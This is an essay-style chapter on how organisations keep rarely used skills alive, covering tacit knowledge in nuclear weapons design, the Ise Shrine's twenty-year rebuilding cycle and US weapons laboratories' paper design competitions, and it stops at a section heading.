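# Exercises and rebuilding cycles that keep unused skills alive

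## What is lost when skilled work stops

Many organisations have *dormant capabilities*, things they must be able to do but currently do rarely or not at all. A weapons laboratory may go decades without making a new weapon. A government office may hand a task to machines but still be responsible for it when the machines fail. Well-kept files are not enough to preserve these capabilities, because the people who could do the work grow old, leave and forget.

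An organisation may still have the documents and some of the equipment, but nobody who has done the work. Britain faced something close to this in the 1980s, when it wanted more rocket motors for the Polaris A3 missiles on its submarines. Three managers at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, describe the case in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability* (Miller, Brown and Alonso, 1987). The motors were a 1960s design, and production had stopped nineteen years before the report. In 1982 the US Navy, acting for Britain, gave Lockheed a contract for motors as close to the originals as possible, because a faithful copy seemed to carry the least technical risk. The original makers, Aerojet and Hercules, needed an extensive programme of tests to produce the motors, which were still not true replicas. Supposedly identical materials had often changed,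 sometimes in ways nobody could identify, and "equivalent" materials were seldom equivalent.

The trouble lay partly in materials and partly in drawings and specifications, which never hold everything the makers knew. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and copy, from *tacit knowledge*, which nobody has written down, and perhaps nobody can, so people pass it on by working together. Their everyday example is riding a bicycle, which children don't learn from a list of instructions.

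If tacit knowledge is held by the people who do the work, an organisation with no real work for them may have to invent some. An *exercise* is work done mainly to keep or test a capability rather than for what it produces.

### Forgetting, and failing to hand on

A skill can disappear in two ways. One is *skill decay*, the loss of trained performance in a person or team during a period without use. A technician who last carried out a procedure six years ago may fumble it today, but because she once knew it, some practice may bring it back. How much she has lost depends on the task and on the *retention interval*, the time between the last practice of a skill and its next use or test. Psychologists have measured this loss for many kinds of work.

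*Generational loss* is the loss of a skill when the people who have it leave before others have learned it. This can happen even if nobody has forgotten anything, for example when the last expert works at full capacity until she retires but has no apprentice.

Veterans losing their skills and a lack of trained successors look the same from outside, since in both cases nobody can do the job when it comes up. But they need different remedies, so an exercise that suits one problem may be nearly useless against the other. Refresher practice keeps veterans sharp but doesn't supply successors. Recruits help only while somebody is still able to teach them.

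Generational loss is also harder to undo. Some archaeologists believe they have recovered the craft of the Paleolithic flint knappers, who made tools by striking flakes off stone. They had no instructions, so they had to work the craft out again. It is only partly possible to tell whether they strike the stone as the original knappers did or have created a new skill with similar results.

### The argument from nuclear weapons

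The 1995 article, which MacKenzie (1996) reprinted with light editing in *Knowing Machines*, uses the flint knappers as an introductory example. Its main argument challenges the common claim in defence policy that nobody can uninvent nuclear weapons. That claim is true if explicit knowledge is enough to make one, because the basic physics is permanently public. MacKenzie and Spinardi asked what would follow if explicit knowledge were not enough. They collected evidence from the first bomb project, from the people who designed weapons in the 1980s, and from countries that tried to copy an existing design.

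The founders of Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory in New Mexico that built the first atomic bombs, already knew most of the physics and thought the rest would be easy. In May 1942 its future director, Robert Oppenheimer, guessed that three experienced men and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory provided for six theoretical physicists and twelve experimentalists, with their assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Most of the surprises were practical problems of casting, moulding, machining and timing things more exactly than anyone had needed to before. According to an article in The Independent, technological skill proved as important as knowledge of nuclear physics.

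MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of the weapons laboratories to find out whether engineers had written everything down since that first attempt. By the late 1980s designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they said they still relied on what they called judgment, a feel for what will work, which parts of a program's output to trust, and whether a small change in a component matters. One designer had tried to put all of it into a classified textbook but gave up because, he said, "It's too dynamic."

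Judgment of this kind takes years to acquire. One interviewee estimated that a new designer, even one with the right background in physics, needs five years to become useful; another estimated that full training takes perhaps ten. Neither figure was measured. Training was close to an apprenticeship. Younger designers worked beside senior ones, who checked their calculations and their readings of test results, and colleagues heavily reviewed every design before it went into production. The group was also so small that its skill could be lost quickly. Two interviewees counted about fifty good designers in the United States in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976, while another counted about seventy.

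The workshops also depended on people. At one stage in making a certain warhead, workers had to see a metal surface turn shiny and then slightly hazy, and no instrument the engineers tried detected this change as well as the eye. For each weapon system, designers at Livermore also received 150 to 200 reports a month about parts with a nick or a scratch, and decided case by case whether the flaw mattered.

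Miller and colleagues told Congress that documentation had never been exact enough to ensure replication, since workers in the plants "learn to bridge the gaps in the specifications". For example, when the plant that assembled the Poseidon missile's warhead raised its production rate and brought in new assemblers, quality fell so far that managers had to halt the line, even though the newcomers had specifications. The experienced engineers then taught them both the procedure and what the design was meant to do. MacKenzie and Spinardi make the same point about documentation, but they quote this Livermore report, so their work adds little independent evidence.

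### What happened to the copyists

Countries that tried to copy a bomb provide a rougher but more independent test of whether explicit knowledge is enough. If it were, a good description should save them most of the work.

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of the first American atomic bomb design, and Soviet leaders decided that copying it would be safest. The copy still took four years, slightly longer than the original project. When Yuli Khariton, who led the work, first asked for seventy people, an official wondered why he needed so many. Khariton ended up needing many times that number, and he said the team had to repeat all the same calculations and experiments.

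Britain was better placed, because more than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. They had to leave the written records behind, but they helped compile a working manual from memory. They could list the components and explain the principle, but they lacked the know-how of the divisions where none of them had worked. For instance, nobody knew how to make a crucible that would hold molten plutonium without reacting with it. Planners in 1944 had imagined a research establishment of fewer than 400 people for reactors and weapons together. By the start of 1952 the programme had over 5,000 non-industrial staff, more than 1,000 of them on weapons. The team had intended to copy the original bomb but changed the design along the way, and the work took five years, longer than the original had taken.

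The closest thing to an experiment in using written records without the people who made them took place in the United States. When Livermore opened in 1952 as a second laboratory, its cleared staff could read everything Los Alamos had on paper, but few of them had designed a weapon, and relations between the two laboratories were poor. Livermore's first two tests were embarrassing failures, and its first success came only in 1955. The comparison is imperfect because Livermore had chosen not to copy Los Alamos.

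MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that none of these histories isolates the effect of tacit knowledge. Every programme except Livermore had to produce its own nuclear material while it worked on the design, so nobody can say how long the design alone would have taken. Funding and urgency also varied between countries. Moreover, first tests outside the United States seem always to have succeeded, which would be surprising if the craft were so hard to learn without a teacher. The record best supports a moderate view, that newcomers with good documents and no teachers succeeded, but with an effort much closer to that of inventing the bomb than to that of copying it.

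### Partly reinvented

MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that the tacit knowledge used to design nuclear weapons may vanish if design stops for long enough (they suggest two generations) and no new designers learn from the old. People could still make the weapons again, but they would have to reinvent part of the work, even with the old files.

They give three reasons not to overstate the point. Later workers would know that the task is possible, which would help them direct their effort and keep them from giving up after early failures. They could borrow know-how from neighbouring trades, such as the civil nuclear industry. And they might manage with much cruder designs than those of the past. These qualifications also apply to other dormant capabilities, where the practical questions are who in related trades still does similar work and whether a simpler version would do.

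Modern equipment helps less than one might expect. Iraq's nuclear weapons programme, which inspectors examined in detail after the 1991 Gulf War, had ample money, a thorough collection of published knowledge and many advanced machines bought abroad, but after about fifteen years it had not produced a weapon. An Israeli air raid in 1981 explains part of the delay, but analysts who studied the programme identified a shortage of skilled people as its main weakness.

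More recently, Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, points out that a weapons complex lasts only if somebody funds the sites, trains the recruits and keeps the organisations working, year after year. As those efforts decline, the complex starts to break down and becomes steadily harder to rebuild. Ritchie welcomes this, because he wants to know how to make disarmament last, but he accepts that a state determined to rebuild, whatever the time and cost, could probably do so.

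### Three to five years

In a report to Congress from the weapons laboratories, Miller and colleagues wrote that without nuclear tests the judgment of weapons scientists could atrophy in as little as three to five years. They cited the experience of the voluntary moratorium of 1958 to 1961, when the United States stopped testing. Their source for that experience was testimony that R. D. Woodruff and R. N. Thorn gave to a House subcommittee in 1985.

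The figure is doubtful because the moratorium lasted about three years, so nobody can have observed a fifth year. The report also conflates skill decay with generational loss. In one place it describes judgment atrophying, but elsewhere its evidence from the moratorium is that skilled staff had begun to leave after three years. Better practice might fix skill decay, but generational loss calls for pay, interesting work and successors.

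Several members of Congress had asked Ray Kidder, a Livermore physicist, to study independently whether inspection, non-nuclear tests and remanufacture could keep the weapons reliable. Livermore's director agreed, and at the same time commissioned a separate report from George Miller, who ran the laboratory's weapons work. Miller and his co-authors argued against any further limits on nuclear testing and for more money for tests. Their claim that expertise would fade quickly supported that argument. Even so, they conceded that experienced staff could probably cope for a while without nuclear tests, and that designers had fixed most past problems without one.

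MacKenzie and Spinardi saw the same difficulty in their own interviews. They warn that some of the testimony was part of a campaign against a test ban, and that some may have been self-justification by an elite whose jobs were at risk. They answer that the minority in the laboratories who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and neither did the computer specialists, who had some reason to talk up their programs. This is a fair answer on whether tacit knowledge matters, but it doesn't show how fast that knowledge fades. Most of the interviewees had also spent their careers on highly refined weapons with thin margins for error, whereas simpler designs tolerate larger errors.

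Older designers remembered that people came to believe their computer programs during the moratorium, rather than that they forgot how to do their jobs. This was especially true of the younger designers once the veterans had left. They lost that confidence when testing resumed and one test showed that they had badly underestimated the effects of ageing on many weapons. Miller and colleagues add the case of a warhead whose explosive the Los Alamos designers had to change for safety during the moratorium. The designers were so sure of the new version that they did not test it as soon as they could, and it entered service in April 1962. When they did test it, it gave a fraction of the expected yield. Within three months they had a redesign that worked, which suggests that they had kept most of their skill but had lacked a way to find their mistakes.

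### Four answers

Organisations have found four main ways to keep a dormant capability alive:

- **Rebuild everything.** A *rebuilding cycle* is an exercise that remakes the complete object at a fixed interval, as the Japanese do with the shrine at Ise.
- **Design without producing.** Designers keep working on new designs, and may go as far as a *prototype*, a complete trial object that they build and test but do not put into production. The American weapons laboratories are the main example.
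- **Drill.** A *drill* is a short, repeated exercise of a defined task against a stated standard. Armed forces rely on drills for tasks that they hope will be rare.
- **Never stop.** People go on doing some of the real work, even where a machine or a supplier could do all of it. Their *live share* is the part of a function's real workload that they still perform themselves.

All four are meant to make *reconstitution* possible, which means returning a dormant or automated function to full human operation. They differ in how much of the work has to be real. Livermore's managers thought that related projects, such as conventional munitions, could slow the erosion of weapons skill but not stop it. But real production, even at a low rate, would have required maintaining a complete manufacturing base for each of 28 types of weapon.

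They also differ over how often the work must be done. A long gap is cheap, but the people who stay may lose their skills, and if the gap outlasts a career, they may leave before they can teach the next generation. Miller and colleagues worried about constant readiness because a trained crew on standby, with nothing productive to do, would either let a process slip through boredom or spoil it by trying to improve it.

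The hardest disagreement is over how to tell whether the skill is still there. People can compare a rebuilt object with the old one, and a drill has a standard that they meet or miss. Designers who never see their work tested must rely mainly on one another's opinions. In 1993 a group of 22 current and retired Los Alamos staff met to discuss the laboratory's future, and several feared that without tests, plenty of people would be willing to vouch for a weapon on very little data.

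## The case for rebuilding the whole thing, as at the Ise Shrine

Ise Jingū is a complex of Shinto shrines in Mie prefecture, central Japan. Its two main sanctuaries are the Inner Shrine, home of the sun goddess Amaterasu, and the Outer Shrine, home of a deity of food. Each has two plots side by side. Every twenty years carpenters build a new sanctuary on the empty plot, priests carry the deity across at night, and workers take the old sanctuary apart. This is called *Shikinen Sengū*, the transfer of a deity in a fixed year. Tradition dates the first transfer to 690. The 62nd took place in 2013, and the 63rd cycle, which began in May 2025, will end in 2033.

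The people who run the cycle present it partly as a way of keeping skills alive. Satoru Otowa, the shrine's deputy head of public relations, told Takahashi (*A virtuous circle*, 2023) that a thatched roof lasts about two decades and that the repetition is "also for the purpose of passing these traditions down through generations". The booklet *Soul of Japan*, quoted in Filmscalpel's *Shikinen Sengu*, goes further and credits the rebuilding with "the transfer of our technical skill and spirit to the next generation".

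If the makers' knowledge is partly tacit, nobody can write a complete list of what to practise. A course or drill covers the tasks somebody thought to include, but people who remake the whole object meet every task, including ones that hardly look like skills, such as growing reeds long enough for the roof. At Ise, the builders can also find mistakes more easily because the previous building is still standing next door. The twenty-year cycle is short enough that some of those who did the work last time can teach those doing it now.

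Builders from outside the shrine find this persuasive. In October 2013, 38 people from Japanese construction companies that work on temples and shrines inspected the old and new buildings during the few months when both were standing. The leader of the visit wrote in the contractors' federation magazine, Nikkenren (2013), that the twenty-year system had impressed him as a way to keep both the techniques and people who know them. His impression came from a one-day visit, though, so the shrine's history is a better test.

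### From the forest to the transfer

The work starts with choosing and felling trees. In January 2025 the emperor approved the choice of national forests in the Kiso valley, in Nagano prefecture, and just across the border in Gifu, according to Fukada (2025), in *式年遷宮はつづく*, a booklet from the shrine's museum. Photographs from the Associated Press (2025) show the opening rite on 2 May, when priests asked the mountain deities for permission to cut. A month later woodcutters in white felled two cypresses about 300 years old. The Independent's *Why Japan's most sacred Shinto shrine has been rebuilt every 20 years* (2025) describes axemen striking from three exact directions for an hour before the first tree fell. On 9 June people brought three of the first logs to the Inner Shrine by river, and the next day about 400 people pulled three more through the streets to the Outer Shrine, according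 to The Japan News' *Sacred logs carried to Japan's famous Ise Jingu shrine* (2025).

Those logs were for ritual use. Residents began hauling timber for the buildings in April 2026, according to Wood Central's *Japan Kicks Off Sacred Ise Shrine Rebuild Using 13,000 Cypress Trees* (2026). Wood Central's *3,000 White-Robed Locals Haul Cypress for Sacred Ise Jingu Rebuild* (2026) reports that about 3,000 people took part on a Saturday in May. They will have moved 360 logs by the end of a second round, scheduled for May to August 2027 in the Ise rebuilding committee's *御樋代木奉迎奉曳* (2025). Each log then needs about four years of preparation. Workers sink it in a pond for two years, stack it outdoors for another, and spend the last year polishing and wrapping it.

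The historian Noboru Okada put the timber for the 62nd cycle at 13,800 cypress logs, each between 200 and 300 years old, in *伊勢の式年遷宮を考える* (Okada, Katsuyama and colleagues, 2013), the record of a symposium at Kogakkan University in Ise. The roofs took 23,000 bundles of miscanthus, a tall grass that workers cut over six to eight years on a hillside the shrine has kept for this purpose since the 1940s.

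Carpenters set the pillars straight into the ground, without foundation stones, and leave the wood bare. According to the abstract of *Japan's Ise Shrine and Its Thirteen-Hundred-Year-Old Reconstruction Tradition* (1998), about thirty rites serve as milestones in the construction. Some also have a practical purpose. Ise City Library's *常若* describes two from the 62nd cycle. At the pillar-raising, eight carpenters drove the pillars firm with mallets. At the ridge-raising about three weeks later, participants took measurements to check whether the main hall stood exactly where the old rules required.

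Meanwhile, other craftspeople remake everything inside. The Encyclopedia of Shinto's *Shikinensengū* entry lists 1,576 articles: 1,085 vestments and furnishings, and 491 sacred treasures, such as looms, weapons, harness, musical instruments and writing tools. Before the transfer, officials check their number, colour and material against the specification. In October 2033 an imperial envoy will call out three times in the dark to announce the deity's departure, and the emperor will bow towards Ise from his palace. Once workers have dismantled the old buildings, the shrine will give the timber to other shrines across Japan.

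The Associated Press puts the cost of the whole cycle at $390 million over about nine years. Sources disagree on how many buildings are rebuilt. The Associated Press gives 125, the Encyclopedia of Shinto gives "over sixty structures", and Visit Mie's *Understanding true "sustainability" as demonstrated by Ise Jingu's 2000-year-old traditions* gives about 170, including gates. The Associated Press probably confused the number of buildings rebuilt with the number of shrines that make up Ise Jingū, which is 125 according to Okada. Many of those shrines are tiny, and the timber goes to 32 of them.

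### Who does the work, and how they learn it

Yukio Lippit, a historian of art and architecture at Harvard, told the Associated Press that ten carpenters' studios are permanently based at Ise and that the shrine brings in others for each cycle. The shrine also runs its own woodworking shop. So a larger group joins the permanent core for a few years each cycle. The Encyclopedia of Shinto gives a figure of "122,000 shrine carpenters", which cannot be a headcount. If it means days of work, it equals about sixty carpenters working 250 days a year for eight years.

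Takami Kawai was one of those who came and left. He was thatching traditional roofs when he mentioned the coming rebuilding to a colleague, who was already working on the preparations. A few days later the organisers asked Kawai for a CV, and they took him on after an interview and some tests. He told Kyoto Journal that he worked at Ise for three and a half years, having missed the first six months, when carpenters rebuild the bridge at the entrance. The mood was "serious, slow and solemn". Each carpenter took one small step a day and was not supposed to hurry one day to rest the next. Kawai said that an artist might add an extra touch, but at Ise exceeding the specification was as much a failure as falling short of it.

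Since then Kawai has started a traditional construction company in Kyoto and a craft school for students from abroad. He planned to return for the 63rd cycle and see it through from the start. He already had a trade when he came to Ise and went back to a closely related one, so most of his skills stayed in use. At Ise he only had to learn how the shrine's methods differ from ordinary traditional building.

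Ideally, a carpenter joins as a novice in his twenties, returns to lead in his forties, and advises in his sixties. Wood Central similarly describes the cycle as a handover from the carpenters who built the present shrine to the apprentices who will take it down. Individual accounts that cover more than one cycle are harder to find, and Kawai's ends before his second rebuilding. The best example in the recent reporting is Soju Ikeda, who was 24 when he drove his grandfather to a felling ceremony forty years ago and heard the tree come down. He now runs a lumber company and manages a society that preserves the old felling technique.

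The gap between cycles is also shorter than it looks. The 62nd transfer was in October 2013 and the first rite of the 63rd was in May 2025, so the organisation as a whole was idle for less than twelve years. Carpenters wait longer than woodcutters because the timber has to season, but the permanent studios never fully disband.

The makers of the ritual objects are in a much weaker position than the carpenters, who have other clients between rebuildings. Ordinary customers don't order ritual objects. Okada said that the work now falls to people whom the Japanese state honours as holders of rare techniques, and he compared them to an endangered species, since a technique will disappear with its last practitioner. In the discussion that followed his talk (Okada, Katsuyama and colleagues, *討論*), the Shinto scholar Sadazumi Motegi said that the makers of a type of vine box had disappeared soon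 after the Second World War, although the shrine had ordered their boxes every twenty years for centuries. One order in twenty years does not support a workshop, and the box-makers evidently had too few other customers. Motegi found it more remarkable that most of the other crafts had survived.

Materials can run out too. One of the sacred swords needs feathers from the crested ibis, which had almost vanished from Japan by 1973, so the shrine obtained four extra feathers during that year's rebuilding for use in the next. The birds are now multiplying again from a pair that China gave to Japan. The arrows need goshawk feathers, and Okada listed the goshawk as endangered in 2013.

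Timber has been the longest-running shortage. The shrine's own mountains had no suitable cypress left by 1304, Fukada writes, and its loggers moved from one province to another until they settled on Kiso in 1709. By the late nineteenth century people had cut so much firewood on the hills around Ise that soil was washing into the river. In 1923 the shrine adopted a forest plan, which *Evolving to Stay the Same* (Wong, 2023) says covers 200 years. In 2013 builders used trees from those hills for the first time in about 700 years. These were thinnings, roughly eighty years old, and made up about a fifth of the timber. Wood Central puts the share for the current cycle at about a quarter. Chikusa (2026) reports that in November 2025 priests and shrine maidens planted 700 more saplings by hand, hoping they will become pillars in 200 years. The rebuilding cycle makes people notice a shortage several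 generations before it becomes fatal, which few training programmes do.

### The break of more than a century

The Outer Shrine had no regular rebuilding between 1434 and 1563, and the Inner Shrine had none between 1462 and 1585. Historians in Ise therefore disagree with the many accounts that call the cycle unbroken. Wood Central, for instance, wrote in April 2026 that Japan had completed the rebuilding "without interruption" every twenty years for thirteen centuries.

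The rebuilding lost its funding before it lost its builders. From the late eleventh century the court had paid for the work with a rice levy on estates throughout the country, but landowners kept winning exemptions, and the levy ended in 1431. The shrine's income from its own estates was shrinking too, with 181 estates still paying in 1452 and only 68 by 1526. Okada sees the Ōnin War, which began in 1467 and left Kyoto in ruins over eleven years, as the root cause. The builders and the makers of ritual objects left the city, so the court would have had nobody to send even if it had found the money. That explains why the gap lasted so long, but not how it began, because the Outer Shrine's next rebuilding was due in about 1454, well before the war.

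Buddhist nuns from a convent near the Inner Shrine, who had been raising money for its bridge, got the rebuilding going again. The Inner Shrine's priests turned down their help because they wanted to keep Buddhism at a distance. The Outer Shrine's priests also refused at first, but a local priest who looked after pilgrims took the nuns' side. Seijun, the head of the convent, obtained a warrant from the emperor and asked warlords for donations. In 1556 one of them, Saitō Dōsan, issued a permit to float about 2,000 timbers down the Kiso River. He died in battle less than three weeks later, but the timber still arrived, and the Outer Shrine had its new buildings in 1563. According to Nakanishi's *Keikōin Shūyō*, Seijun's successor Shūyō then collected for both shrines, and the warlords Oda Nobunaga and Toyotomi Hideyoshi gave large sums. Both shrines held their transfers in 1585.

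Nobody who built in 1563 can have worked on the rebuilding of 1434. The cycle is meant to prevent such a complete loss of experienced builders, yet the shrine was still rebuilt. Several things probably helped. The priests had detailed registers of the buildings and treasures, some dating from 804. They had also kept up their yearly rites, so they knew what the buildings were for. Some construction had taken place between the full rebuildings, including a temporary home for the Inner Shrine's deity in 1575. Most importantly, Japan still had many carpenters who used similar joints. MacKenzie and Spinardi expected neighbouring trades to help anyone who had to reinvent nuclear weapons, and at Ise such trades seem to have supplied much of the skill needed.

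The rebuilding that resumed differed somewhat from the one that had stopped. Ripsaws and bench planes spread in Japan from the middle of the Muromachi period (1336 to 1573). Carpenters had previously finished timber with adzes and spear-shaped planes, which left a rippled surface, and the new planes left it smooth. Later they also began to cut a slot down the back of each pillar to control cracking. Even the long seasoning of the timber is fairly recent. Okada quotes a record of the Outer Shrine's rebuilding of 1268, when pillars reached the site on 15 and 16 August and the builders were due to raise the ridge on the 23rd. Wood Central's claim that carpenters have never shortened the four-year preparation is therefore doubtful. Its claim that they use no nails is also doubtful, because smiths at Ise made nails for the shrine buildings until the nineteenth century.

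The treasures also changed over time. The sacred swords should have straight blades, but surviving examples from the Muromachi period are curved, like the ordinary swords of the time. Their makers followed this fashion even though they had a specification, inspectors and an old sword to copy. In 1920 a commission began to study old pieces and texts to restore the original forms, and many people consider the set of 1929 the finest that craftsmen have made for the shrine. That success owed a good deal to scholarship, because craftsmen copying one another had preserved errors along with the skill.

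A second break, in 1871, affected the priests rather than the carpenters. The new Meiji government dismissed nearly all the hereditary priests of Ise at once and appointed others on state salaries. When the prince who headed the shrine asked the new priests what certain customs meant, they apparently replied that they had taken up their posts in May 1871 and knew nothing about earlier times. In 1882 the prince founded a school, now Kogakkan University, to recover the old traditions. The shrine was rebuilt two years before the dismissals and again in 1889, but a rebuilding cycle protects what the builders know, and it did not preserve the knowledge of the dismissed priests.

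The last interruption was short. After Japan's defeat in 1945, the emperor postponed the rebuilding planned for 1949, and it took place in 1953. A timeline from the rebuilding committee shows that this was 24 years after the previous rebuilding, so many people who had worked on the 1929 buildings must still have been alive.

### Nobody knows why it is twenty years

There is no good evidence for the Ise City Tourism Association's claim that the founders set the twenty-year cycle to make sure each generation passed its techniques to the next. Wong, writing for the prefecture's tourism site, admits that "no one knows for certain" why the rebuilding takes place. Other suggestions are that twenty years is as long as stored rice keeps, or that it matches the stages of a human life. Otowa's explanation, that twenty years is the life of a thatched roof, is the most practical.

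The early history makes it rather unlikely that the rebuilding began as a way to train craftsmen. In the ancient period the court sent a master builder and forty carpenters from the capital, and Ise could not have rebuilt its shrines without them. They regularly worked on palaces, so their skill did not depend on Ise. The court's workshops also began the treasures in July and delivered them in September, whereas today's makers need eight years or more. Okada concludes that craftsmen in antiquity could have produced such things at any time, and that people came to value the cycle as a way of handing on techniques only once those techniques were rare. Passing on skill seems to have been an effect of the rebuilding that its organisers later adopted as one of its purposes.

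In 812 three other great shrines, Sumiyoshi, Kashima and Katori, were also rebuilding all their halls every twenty years. Officials complained of the burden and got permission to renew only the main halls and repair the rest as needed. Many shrines that once had such cycles gave them up, as Lippit points out, so the survival of Ise's cycle doesn't prove that rebuilding cycles work.

### Faith, money and a fixed design

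Religion is the obvious reason why Ise survived when others did not. Motegi traces the continuity to the yearly rites, above all the autumn harvest festival. Priests have to offer the new rice every year, and they cannot decently do so in a hall that is falling down, so there was pressure to rebuild even when nothing had been rebuilt for a century. People at Ise want the finished building, which creates a pressure that an exercise in the strict sense lacks. But faith also got in the way when the priests turned down the nuns' money, and it could not replace funding.

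The rebuilding cycle was stable when it had a reliable source of money. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1867, the government gave 30,000 koku of rice, about 150,000 bushels, for the work, and it took place regularly. The Meiji state then paid until 1945. Since the war the shrine has been a private religious body that depends on its supporters, and it has completed four rebuildings. The Tokugawa-era shrine also protected itself by keeping a spare. Through thirteen rebuildings, it left the old sanctuary standing beside the new one for another twenty years, which also gave the next builders a full-size model.

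A rebuilding cycle can continue without a rich funder. Every June, four Quechua-speaking communities in the Peruvian Andes renew the Q'eswachaka, a rope bridge over the Apurímac River. Families bring cords they have twisted from local grass, and over a few days the builders braid these into cables, stretch them across the gorge and weave the sides. The pandemic prevented the 2020 renewal, and the worn bridge collapsed in March 2021. The communities had a new one up that June. Missing one renewal destroyed the bridge but did little harm to the skill, since nearly everyone who had worked on it in 2019 was still there. At Ise, the buildings can survive a late renewal, but the crafts may not.

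Both cases also rely on a design that hardly changes. The Tokugawa government required the shrine to keep to the old methods when rebuilding and attempt nothing new. The hardest test of that principle came in 1906, when two advisers told the Meiji emperor that the supply of big cypresses would run out. They proposed standing the pillars on stone and laying concrete beneath the floor, so the buildings would last fifty or sixty years while new trees grew. This was sensible advice for the buildings, but it would have left most of a working lifetime between rebuildings. The emperor refused because he wanted the shrine to show how the Japanese had built in ancient times, and he set aside a forest for it instead.

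A fixed design makes the rest of the work easier, because the old building is the standard, builders know a century ahead what materials they will need, and what a carpenter learned last time is still correct. But it also limits which skills the cycle can keep alive. Kawai's rule that an improvement counts as a failure suits copying, and it means that nobody at Ise practices working out what a different building would need.

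## The case for designing without producing, as in nuclear weapons laboratories

Since the 1990s, the American nuclear weapons laboratories have tried to maintain their designers' judgement by designing warheads that they do not produce. Carpenters at Ise succeed by matching the old shrine, but weapons designers sometimes have to depart from the old model because materials go out of production, parts age and the armed forces may want something different. They then have to judge how a change will affect the rest of the weapon.

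The problem dates from 1992, when the United States stopped nuclear explosive tests. Two of its laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, design the nuclear part of a warhead. A third, Sandia National Laboratories, designs the other components and makes the warhead work with the missile or aircraft that carries it. All three belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency within the Department of Energy. During the Cold War, Los Alamos and Livermore competed to design new warheads, each working with its own branch of Sandia. Physics Today's *Academies urge new weapons designs* (2015) reports more than fifty of these competitions. Only some ended in a prototype, because building one every time would have cost too much, but nuclear tests let the designers check their judgement regularly.

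After 1992 the Department of Defense asked for no fundamentally new warheads, and for much of the time Congress restricted work on new designs. Laboratory staff mostly maintained existing weapons. Congress later ordered a study of how the laboratories checked their work and practised design. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) found plenty of activity, but its main concern was that nobody was taking a new weapon from concept to an engineering prototype good enough, in principle, to join the stockpile.

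### Why maintenance was not enough

In a life-extension programme, engineers replace the parts of a warhead that have deteriorated or soon will. The committee judged that the programmes of the time largely rebuilt the original nuclear design, with some changes of material. These programmes gave people real work and deadlines, but the original designers had already made the hardest choices.

Sandia's designers had more practice than those at the other two laboratories because they had to design replacements for obsolete components that nobody could make any longer. They could also still test whole systems, with a mock-up in place of the nuclear part. But every new component had to fit an old warhead, so the committee thought that even Sandia's staff lacked experience of designing from scratch. The end of nuclear testing affected the three laboratories unequally, and the difference seems to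 have depended on how much of the design they could still change and how much they could test.

Los Alamos and Livermore relied heavily on checking each other's calculations. According to the National Academies committee, each of the three laboratories took part in about 800 reviews of weapons work a year, half of them internal. A few of these reviews resembled design exercises. In 1996 and 1997, two independent teams reassessed the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles, from its design, test history and inspection records. In 2001, Livermore took on the refurbishment of the W80, a cruise missile warhead that Los Alamos had designed, so Livermore's staff had to understand the design before they could change it. Los Alamos then reviewed their work.

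In 2008 the two laboratories also set up an arrangement that lets the director of each ask a team at the other for an independent assessment of a weapon his own laboratory is responsible for. The team uses its own methods and computer models and reports only to the director who asked. Several current and former directors considered it important to the arrangement's success that no funding depends on the assessment and nobody wins or loses.

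The committee thought well of peer review. Its members suspected that much of the benefit comes before the review, when designers recalculate everything and notice that something looks wrong. They looked for cases in which review had missed a problem but found no clear example. That is only mildly reassuring, because without nuclear tests a missed problem may stay hidden. They also heard that Sandia's own reviewers had overlooked a mathematical error in a safety system. A reviewer from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, who had not worked on weapons systems, found it.

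Reviewing also exercises only part of a designer's skill. Reviewers start from someone else's proposal, and can spend a career finding faults in old designs without having to propose a new one and get it built.

Work for outside customers could not fill the gap either, because it did not require anyone to design a warhead. In 2013 other federal agencies paid for $1.656 billion of research in the weapons complex. This work made up 36% of Sandia's budget, 18% of Livermore's and 9% of Los Alamos's. It helped the laboratories attract and keep good people, and some projects used technology similar to that in weapons work, such as radar.

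### Two rounds of design on paper

The Submarine-Launched Ballistic Missile Warhead Protection Program, sponsored by the Navy and the Department of Energy in the 1990s, was an early attempt to give designers a new problem. Los Alamos and Livermore both worked with Sandia on possible replacements in case one of the two types of warhead on the Navy's Trident missiles developed a serious fault. Designers would have to vouch for any replacement without a nuclear test.

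No new warhead entered production as a result. Little is public about what the participants learned, but the exercise probably gave them some of their first practice at designing something they knew they could never fully test. The National Academies committee wrote that the few design competitions since 1992 were largely extensive studies that stopped before full engineering and prototype hardware, which presumably applies to this programme too.

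The Reliable Replacement Warhead competition of the 2000s was more ambitious. Livermore and Sandia's California branch formed one team, and Los Alamos and Sandia's New Mexico branch formed the other. According to the National Academies committee, the warhead had to be highly reliable, and safer and more secure than existing ones. Factories had to be able to make it fairly easily from available materials, without some of the hazardous substances in older weapons, and the laboratories had to be able to certify it without a nuclear test. The new warhead would have kept the explosive yields and military roles of those already in service.

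Both teams produced innovative designs, and NNSA chose Livermore's in 2007. Congress cancelled the programme in 2008, before anyone had completed the engineering or made a prototype. The exercise therefore covered conceiving and debating a design, but it ended before the designers could find out whether a factory could make it.

The competition motivated people. Dimitri Kusnezov, NNSA's chief scientist, told Physics Today that it had "brought people together in ways that challenged themselves across the complex". He also remembered how fiercely the two laboratories had tried to outdo each other.

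The competition also left a good deal of bitterness. Each team had to criticise the other's design in a large meeting attended by the designers, their managers, and officials from NNSA and the Department of Defense. The criticism led to substantive improvements in both designs, but the teams had not had a chance to discuss the objections privately, as scientists and engineers, before they faced the people who would choose between the designs. The National Academies committee found that the resentment between the laboratories and their mistrust of NNSA persisted in 2015.

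The committee recommended that NNSA write down the requirements and selection criteria before any work begins, and let the competing laboratories review each other's designs and answer criticism before outsiders see the results. It did not conclude that competition itself was a mistake. The two changes would cost nothing. The private assessments that began in 2008 had already shown that the two laboratories could examine each other's work without quarreling, though they were not competing for a prize in those assessments.

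### Did the skill fade or change?

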